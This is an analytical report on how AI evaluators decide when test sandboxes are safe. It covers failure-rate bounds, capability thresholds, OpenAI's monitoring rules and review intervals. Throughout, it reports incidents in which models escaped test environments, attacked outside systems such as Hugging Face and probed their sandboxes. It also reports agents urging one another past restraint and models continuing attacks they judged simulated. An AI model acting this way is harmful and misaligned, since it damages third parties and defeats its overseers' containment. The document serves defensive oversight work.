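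To keep the connection open for Mythos 5, someone would have had to write a different assumption, that the model could attack outsiders but would not. The evidence for it would have been the model's alignment training and a lack of known incidents. An owner might still have signed that entry, but would have seen how much depended on the model not attacking.

The second entry makes an assumption about the network rather than the model, so engineers can test it before the first run. AISI is making a similar change to its cyber ranges and will require a justification each time it grants internet access. Agents could still download many of the tools they need from approved sources. But OpenAI's agents got out through a service that provided such downloads, so a flaw in the download service would also refute the assumption.

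### What a clean record proves

The evidence for a default is often that nothing has gone wrong so far. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of a failure, such as an attack on an outside system, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set that probability to 5%:

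(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean runs would be less than 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

Evaluators rarely have enough runs to rule out small risks. The five models that stayed within scope in AISI's July tests made 44 runs between them. Even if all five shared the same failure rate, that rate could still be about 7%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 23,500, the rate found in Anthropic's July review, an evaluator would need about 70,000 runs without a failure.

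The expected number of failures is the number of runs multiplied by the failure rate. At a rate of 1%, another 300 runs would produce three failures on average, and 10,000 runs would produce 100. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 97% chance of passing a 300-run check without a failure. Over 141,000 runs, roughly the number Anthropic reviewed in July, it would fail about 14 times. An approval that relies on a check with no failures should therefore also limit how many runs it covers.

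The bound is too optimistic if the runs affect one another, as they did at AISI. When one failure makes others more likely, 300 runs provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, or about 2% after 300 apparently clean runs. Anthropic's run with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would have counted as clean for about seven months.

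Neither the bound nor the expected number of failures carries over to a new model. AISI found that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. An evaluator therefore cannot simply adjust the old model's rate to account for the new model's ability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can still be applied to a system that has changed. A claim that consists only of a count of clean runs does not carry over, so the count starts again at zero for the new model.

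### The assumptions nobody doubts

People tend to write down the assumptions they already doubt and leave out the ones that seem too obvious to mention. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines were offline, so neither had an evident reason to list this as a risk. Dewar and colleagues concede that unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, and they expect the most serious disruption to come from judgements that an organisation has started to treat as facts. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Leveson describes a bias that helps explain this. People who cannot think of a way for something to happen may conclude that it is impossible or very unlikely.

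A partial remedy is to start from the settings rather than from people's worries. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ask what would have to be true for each choice in a plan to be right. In a test environment, an engineer can write an entry for every configuration setting that affects what the model can reach or do, including those that look safe. The entry for "no internet access" would need evidence, such as a failed attempt to connect.

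A structured search can find much that experienced staff have missed. Leveson reports that researchers who looked systematically for warning signs at a drinking-water treatment plant found 43, only six of which the plant's operators were already using. Managers and staff considered 14 of the signs important enough to add to the plant's safety system. Nobody knows how many signs the systematic method itself missed.

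Outsiders can help because they have not learned to take the same things for granted. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's model was *not* safe to deploy, to counter its developers' tendency to look for confirmation. Their review took six people about one day a week for three months, which is too slow to repeat for every new checkpoint. A more realistic approach could be for an evaluator to have outsiders examine the whole record occasionally and its own staff update the entries for each model.

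A longer list of assumptions is not always better. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 safety metrics a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. Dewar and colleagues still prefer to include too many assumptions at first and remove the less important ones later. An evaluator can also leave an entry open when evidence is missing. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of possible objections to its own safety case and marks some of them as unresolved.

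Even a complete list of settings might not have included OpenAI's assumption that agents on separate attempts would stay separate, because there was no setting for communication between them. To find it, someone would have had to consider the worst the agents could do with the shared package service. Leveson recommends worst-case analysis for this reason, but it covers only the cases that analysts think of.

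## Capability thresholds as the trigger

In the containment entry for a model from 2024, the observation that would refute the assumption was any model completing a cyber range from start to finish. A capability threshold like this makes a review or a new protection mandatory once a model's measured ability reaches the stated level, whether or not the testers think they need one. AISI's range results had passed such a level before its July 2026 tests, but apparently no rule required anyone to act on them.

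Developers' frontier safety frameworks consist largely of thresholds like this. Most of the duties they trigger concern releasing a model or securing its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Few apply to the environment where the developer tests the model.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities such as hacking and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Testing is part of development, so the safeguards required at Critical also apply to test environments.

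The trigger did not apply in July. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, which put conditions on its release. OpenAI described the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as "even more capable", but never intended to release it, so conditions on release did not affect it. OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical either. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

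A Critical model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, says this threshold "sounds extremely high". The July incident supports that criticism for containment, because models that OpenAI had not rated Critical found unknown flaws and left their test environment. The threshold was chosen to mark the danger of attacks on many well-defended systems, so it is too high for deciding whether one sandbox will hold.

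A threshold also stops prompting reviews once every new model is above it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

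Anthropic (2026) records changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, including version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The record describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but none for hacking. A model reaches the AI research threshold if it doubles the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance. Earlier versions required Anthropic to adopt stricter deployment and security standards when a model crossed a threshold. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, added published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from Anthropic's deployed models. In 2025, Anthropic also committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards, which is one way to avoid running out of levels.

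The record mentions safety testing only as a reason to relax protections. In 2024, Anthropic was planning to let outside testers have the usual safeguards adjusted once it had checked that they were trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose. It called this vetting a "compensating control". But a trustworthy partner can still misconfigure a machine, as Irregular did.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model that could give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks needed tighter security around its weights and a safety case before release. For the levels on AI research, the framework also required a safety case for large-scale internal use. Google also sets alert thresholds. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google's rule that when a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI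 Safety Council review and approve the response plan. This is close to a review trigger because people outside the team that ran the test must make a decision, but the quoted rule does not require the plan to cover the test environment.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had thresholds for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for autonomy. Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would let only a core research team use it. For a critical-risk model, it would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. These rules limit who can use the model, but not its access to other systems.

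The frameworks also give evaluators a reason to loosen their environments. The common features that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies include an intention to evaluate models without underestimating their full capabilities. To do this, evaluators switch off filters and supply tools, which adds risk that the usual duties on release do not offset.

### OpenAI's monitoring rule

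Before July, OpenAI chose which activities to monitor based on how risky it thought they were, and this left out the evaluations in which the incident happened. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced requirements that also depend on the model's capability.

| Models | Activities | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's capability or above | Evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools | Monitoring of actions and written reasoning |
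| Astra | Every use with tools | The same monitoring |
| Astra and cyber models | All research work | The strictest isolation |
| Any other model | Cyber-related research work | The strictest isolation |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades. The monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning.

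This is the clearest published case of a capability threshold that applies to the test environment. Using an existing model as the threshold also avoids some of the difficulty of measurement, because an engineer only has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol, which is often obvious before testing. The rule would have covered the research model behind the July incident, since OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to Sol.

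OpenAI has a practical reason to set a threshold for monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored model. But models below the threshold can cause incidents too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* finds that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend in their ability to develop working exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6 were therefore probably less capable hackers than Sol, yet both broke into real systems. If Anthropic had used OpenAI's threshold for monitoring, it would probably have missed those incidents. The last row of the table would have helped, because it applies to a hacking test whatever the model's score.

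The monitoring rule adds a protection but doesn't require anyone to reconsider the containment default, so an evaluator could comply and still leave an internet connection open. OpenAI addressed that separately, through the isolation requirements. EconoTimes reports that by 18 November OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools and to all activity by its frontier research models. Within three months, the threshold at Sol's capability had therefore lost much of its importance.

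### The test that comes too late

Suppose engineers approve an environment on the assumption that the model inside has less than some level *T* of hacking ability. They then test a new model whose ability, *A*, nobody knows yet. If *A* is below *T*, the test is safe and nothing needs to change. If *A* is at or above *T*, the test shows that the engineers need a stronger environment, but only after the model has spent the whole test in the weaker one. The threshold therefore protects later tests but not the one that first reveals the problem.

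If the test underestimates a model that is above *T*, the danger lasts longer, because evaluators keep testing the model in an environment meant for weaker ones. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its threshold evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

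This circularity is worst for hacking, because the ability being tested is the same one that could let the model escape its sandbox. By contrast, an evaluator can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it questions, and knowing the answers does not help the model escape.

A developer can reduce the delay by acting while it is still unsure whether a model meets the threshold. On 7 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It tightened its monitoring of the model because of that doubt, more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. But even the doubt came from testing Astra, which happened after OpenAI had begun to secure its research systems in response to the Hugging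 Face incident. If Astra had been ready a month earlier, its first hacking tests might have run in the environment that failed in July.

Anthropic dealt with a similar doubt by adding a lower threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Like OpenAI's threshold at Sol, this one relies on comparing a new model with an existing one, which is much easier than deciding whether the new model has reached an abstract level.

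### Margins, offline tests and stages

An evaluator can assume that a new model is more capable than its predecessor by some margin, and choose the environment for the first test accordingly. That choice then depends on a forecast instead of the test's own result. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that arrives three months after its predecessor should be able to complete cyber tasks about 1.6 times as long, so preparing for tasks twice as long would seem cautious.

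The leaps that Epoch AI found are a reason not to rely on such a calculation. A margin based on the earlier trend would have been least adequate for Mythos and Sol, two of the models that later acted outside their test environments. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meant to keep a model below a threshold while the company continued to scale it up. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and considered this a minimal risk as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

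A margin on a hacking score also doesn't account for changes in how a model behaves. OpenAI describes a model that could work towards an objective through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Testing offline first makes it less important to forecast the model's capabilities. If the model crosses the threshold offline, the evaluator has its answer without having given the model a connection to misuse. A score below the threshold is harder to interpret because missing software may explain it. The evaluator can then repeat the test with approved downloads. This again raises the question of whether access is safe, but approved downloads expose far less than an open connection would.

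OpenAI has adopted this approach for training, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But that a machine is offline is itself a safety assumption, and it was false for Irregular's machines. OpenAI's research environment failed again in September, when a model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

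OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to get past its barriers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This is better evidence about a sandbox than a score on a cyber range, because it tests the barrier that has to contain the model. However, the results apply only to the models that took part, and a stronger successor may get through.

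Developers can also widen a model's access in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage. During research, as 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In internal deployment, employees use the model outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and filters. Before internal deployment, it tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misconduct, partly by replaying records of coding sessions.

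The same caution can apply within a stage. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

Stages limit the damage a model can do before anyone knows it well, but good behaviour in one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, a model that has only run offline has had little chance to misuse an internet connection. Stages also do little to make the hacking tests safer, because those tests take place during research with the filters off. For those tests, an evaluator would do best to start offline and use the margin to decide how secure the offline environment needs to be.

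### Similar ability, different behaviour

All these remedies rely on measuring capability. Anthropic has since compared its models in simulations, and the results suggest that capability only partly explains the incidents.

The company built tests that recreate elements of its own incidents and of those at other companies. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Others require the model to probe or break its sandbox's boundary to succeed. Another imitates part of the attack on Hugging Face. In the capture-the-flag task, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in these ways about 30% of the time.

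If Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as the model it replaced, a trigger based on capability alone would treat it as no less dangerous, even though it attacked far less often. By contrast, AISI found GPT-6 Astra more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 but spent much longer checking whether the internet was real. When questioned, it also acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased, which Mythos 5 did not. It is less certain that the two models acted differently, because the internal model usually continued its attack when researchers reran it.

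Anthropic cautions that the replication's 30% may partly measure how often the models attack something they correctly believe to be fake, because they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on Anthropic's related tests, so its 80% result exaggerates how much models in general have improved. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its successive released models, and that adding alignment training reduced it on a test the models had not trained on. But it could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, which makes it hard to predict whether the next model will be better.

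Even the lower rate is far too high for an open connection. If a real test had the same flaws and the runs were independent, a rate of 30% would give a 97% chance of at least one severely harmful action in ten runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰). To keep the chance below 5% over 43 runs, the number AISI ran with Mythos 5, the rate would have to be below about 0.12%. By the 3/*n* bound, showing that would take some 2,500 clean runs. Anthropic built its scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in a well-designed test should be much lower. Still, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its runs at AISI, which were not designed to provoke it.

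### Triggers based on propensity

Propensity test results can justify tightening containment, but they are a poor reason to loosen it, because evaluators can test only the situations they have thought of. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution in scope. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

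Propensity also depends on the setting and on how much the model reasons. OpenAI found that its models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A rate measured under those conditions therefore cannot justify a containment default for an evaluation that runs without them. Agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident, and some agents turned to riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. Evaluators who raise the reasoning limit to bring out a model's full ability may therefore also raise its propensity.

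Training records could provide an earlier warning. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools had become more common as training went on, as had unauthorised messages between agents. A rule requiring a review when such behaviour became more frequent might have prompted one before the July evaluation without a new and possibly dangerous test, which is an advantage over a capability threshold. However, OpenAI saw these trends only in retrospect, after using what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they would probably have been harder to detect at the time.

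Capability is still a better basis than propensity for the default level of containment. Propensity hardly matters if a model cannot attack an outside organisation, and even a usually restrained model may do so in an unexpected situation if it has the ability. An evaluator can therefore set containment by what the model could do, and tighten it when a propensity test or a training record gives cause for concern.

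### Reassessment during a run

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a criticism by Daniel Alabi, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a static assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with too little context. A long task can create new risks as it proceeds and the system gains new capabilities. Each change should lead to a fresh assessment of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

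Alabi commented three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and OpenAI had relied on a tested sandbox as well as on any view of the model's intent. But later accounts support the main point. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. OpenAI's agents gained credentials, access to further systems and help from other agents during their runs. A capability score from before the run doesn't reflect any of these.

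An agent's restraint can also lapse during a run. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. An assessor who checked during the pause might have concluded that the agent was behaving well.

Stopping a run to repeat a full evaluation after every change would be impractical. An evaluator could instead name in advance a few events that call for a new decision, such as contact with an address outside the range, a message from an agent in another run, or the use of unfamiliar credentials. OpenAI has already automated one such check and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. Other events are harder to define. Stealing credentials is part of the task on a cyber range, so a monitor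 would need an accurate list of the range's own credentials to recognise a real person's password.

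## Scheduled reviews as the trigger

A capability threshold or a monitor prompts a review only after someone has measured or noticed something, while a scheduled review happens regardless. If an evaluator has to re-examine every containment default once a quarter, its staff will also check the ones that seem to be working, some of which may have failed months earlier. Nobody noticed Anthropic's earliest known incident for about seven months. An engineer who had tried each quarter to reach the internet from Irregular's test machines would probably have found the open connection much sooner.

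How long a fault survives depends on how often people look and how good they are at finding it. Suppose that a fault appears at a random moment, that reviews take place every *T* months, and that each review has a probability *q* of finding the fault. The first review comes *T*/2 months later on average. Reviewers need 1/*q* attempts on average, and each attempt after the first adds another *T* months, so the expected delay is

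*T*/2 + (1/*q* − 1) × *T* = *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

If reviewers meet quarterly and always find a fault, it stays in place for an average of 1.5 months. If they have only a 50% chance of finding it at each review, the average rises to 4.5 months. For yearly reviews, the figures are 6 and 18 months. Reviewers will never find the fault if the faulty environment is not on their list, however often they meet.

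### Intervals in policies and laws

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses Anthropic's models as they stood on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

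California's SB 53 (which became law in 2025), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also set review intervals. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | What the developer must do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's policy | Commission an outside check that it followed its own procedures | About once a year |
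| SB 53 | Review its safety framework | At least once a year |
| SB 53 | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets |
| RAISE Act | Review its safety framework | At least once a year |
| EU code | Assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it | At least once a year |
| EU code | Update its report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

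None of these duties expressly requires anyone to examine a test environment. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work, and the yearly outside check covers procedure rather than results. SB 53 comes closer, because a framework has to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight. But the statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm in the 2026 incidents was far below that threshold, so a developer could have reviewed its framework on time without examining its cyber ranges.

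The EU code also calls for developers to run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they define by time, computing power or what the model can access. A developer could therefore choose to run these tests whenever a model gains internet access. The code would then require the developer to test the model again, but would not explicitly require it to check whether the environment's safety assumptions still held.

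This gap in the laws may come from the developers' frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes those frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### An interval from a doubling time

A developer can instead base the review interval on how fast models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

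If an ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. Suppose that someone approved a default with room for the ability to grow by a factor *m*. The room runs out when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *m*, which is after *D* × log₂(*m*) months. The evaluator also needs time to measure the new models, reach a decision and change the environment. If that takes *a* months, then

review interval ≤ *D* × log₂(*m*) − *a*

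For example, a containment record might treat a default as safe until a model can complete four-hour tasks. If the best current model can complete two-hour tasks, *m* is 2, and at METR's doubling time models will reach the four-hour limit in 3.6 months. If the evaluator needs a month to act, it has to start the review within 2.6 months. A month leaves little spare time, since METR needs at least one or two weeks just to run a time-horizon evaluation.

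Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. AISI's estimates come from its own cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow fourfold | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
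|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, trend since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The estimates are not strictly comparable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI's February estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while METR and Lyptus use 50%. But by any of these estimates, the yearly review in the laws is too slow for a default that was approved with room for only one doubling.

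A review interval can become too long as progress speeds up. METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the ability doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). A team that chose a seven-month interval then, to allow for one doubling, would now see the ability grow almost fourfold between reviews. The pace may well increase again. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had already reached it. Each review should therefore use the latest estimate of the pace to set the date of the next one.

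Errors in the starting horizon matter more than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, or about 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were systematically wrong by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is 4.3 months of progress, which is longer than the interval between reviews when *m* is 2.

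Evaluators have another reason to distrust a published starting point. METR publishes horizons only for public models, but evaluators often test unreleased ones. If an unreleased model is three months ahead of the public ones and *m* is 2, most of the margin is used up before the first run.

The formula also treats progress as smooth, but models arrive one at a time. A default can stay equally safe for two months and then become much less safe on the day a new checkpoint arrives. The formula therefore gives the latest date for a review, and a new model should bring the review forward.

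### What task length leaves out

Task length is a rough proxy for the risk that containment fails. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a horizon measured on its tasks may overstate what a model could do to an unfamiliar company's network. However, some of the 2026 failures, such as those in the Irregular tests, required very little ability.

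A 50% success rate is also the wrong level for judging containment. A model that gets past a barrier once in 100 attempts would escape repeatedly over a large set of runs, but its time horizon would hardly reflect this. METR does not report time horizons for very high or very low success rates, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks.

METR runs its attempts at each task independently, so the measure also leaves out cooperation between agents, which mattered in the OpenAI incident. Like any capability score, it doesn't measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do.

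The risk also doesn't rise in step with task length. A sandbox may hold against every model for a year and then fail against the first one that finds a flaw, even if that model's horizon is only slightly longer than its predecessor's. Evaluators can reasonably use the formula to decide how soon to review a default again, but not to conclude that the default is safe until then.

### Anthropic's spring security effort

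In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

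As part of this work, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run. In the same month, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a real company from a machine at Irregular that had no such block. Anthropic wrote that what the work "missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

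This effort began because of a judgement that risk was growing, but a scheduled review with the same scope would have missed the same problem, because nobody had put the partners' machines on the list of systems to review. People who draw up such lists tend to include the systems they are responsible for, and nobody at Anthropic managed Irregular's network. An evaluator could avoid this by listing every place where a model runs with its safeguards off, whoever owns the machines.

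Anthropic did carry out a sweep of this kind on its training environments that spring. It had found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, and its staff could no longer keep up with the flaws its monitors were flagging. So in April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as misconfiguration and tasks a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

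After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Both searches followed known problems but covered environments nobody had suspected. The results suggest that a scheduled check would also find a fair number of faults, at least the first time.

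### What the risk reports covered

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk: two from chemical and biological weapons, one from sabotage by AI models, and one from automated research. A model breaking into an outside company during a test does not fit naturally into any of them. The report has sections on monitoring Anthropic's coding tool, reviewing code changes and general security, and considers whether a model could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own.

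The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The January incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August, involved an early version of that model. It would not necessarily have changed the rating, because attacking outsiders to complete a task is different from sabotaging one's developer. But the incident was evidence of how the model behaved with an open connection, and the report was written without it.

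In April, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an additional assessment for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the update described how the company monitors its internal coding agents, and the August Risk Report covered the same system in more detail.

The August report came out on the 14th but assessed the company as of 15 July, so it used the full 30 days that the policy allows. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, nine days after the assessment date. The policy lets a report include later information but does not guarantee that that information will be complete. At METR's doubling time, an ability could also grow by about a fifth in 30 days.

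The August report revealed a different lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the filters off for eleven months on conversations with its contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the document, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure led to a retroactive downgrade of the February rating for biological weapons. The lapse resembles a containment default, since a protection was missing and nothing happened to draw attention to it. The February report had described the filters as a protection, so assessing them on paper evidently did not establish that they were switched on everywhere.

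Regular publication can still lead a company to disclose facts it might otherwise withhold. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### Ten-year reviews in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators in many countries require a periodic safety review of each power station, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide treats these as an addition to routine reviews, such as those of proposed modifications, and special reviews after significant events. Operators continue both kinds between periodic reviews. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European regulators ran special "stress tests" on the EU's nuclear plants without waiting for each plant's next periodic review.

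The periodic review is needed because routine reviews usually deal with one change at a time. A plant may undergo hundreds of small modifications, each of them acceptable, while its equipment ages and safety standards rise. Every ten years, the operator compares the whole plant with current standards. Test environments also change piecemeal. One engineer raises the token limit, another adds a tool, and a third runs more agents at once. None of these changes may seem to need a review, but together they can undermine the original approval.

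The agency's guide also lists 14 subjects that a review should cover, including the plant's actual condition, the ageing of its equipment, its procedures and the experience of other plants. A similar standard list would have helped Anthropic in the spring if it had included evaluations run by partners.

The United States does not require these ten-year reviews. Its nuclear regulator relies on continuous inspection, rules that it updates as it learns from events, and a separate review when an operator applies to renew a licence. This is a serious argument against scheduled reviews, because they may find little if problems are already being caught as they arise. But the American approach depends on permanent on-site inspectors and operators who must report events. The organisations running AI tests in early 2026 had nothing comparable. They learned of some incidents only by searching old transcripts,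 so they needed scheduled reviews more than an American nuclear plant does.

A ten-year review interval suits a machine whose design is largely fixed and whose parts wear out slowly. An AI evaluator puts a new, more capable model into the same environment every few months, so it can adopt the combination of scheduled and event-driven reviews but not the ten-year interval.

### Late, rushed and postponed reviews

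A fixed date can distort the work, as Anthropic's early experience shows. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had completed the latest round three days late because its teams had wanted more time to bring out what the models could do. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

Extending the interval to six months was reasonable at the time. When an ability doubled every seven months, it grew about 1.8 times in six months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it grows that much in three months and more than threefold in six. The extension improved each evaluation but made the gap between evaluations more dangerous, and that danger grew as progress accelerated. Evaluators can avoid some of this tradeoff between thorough and frequent evaluation by separating quick checks from slow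 ones. A careful estimate of a model's ability takes weeks, but checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes minutes, and Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

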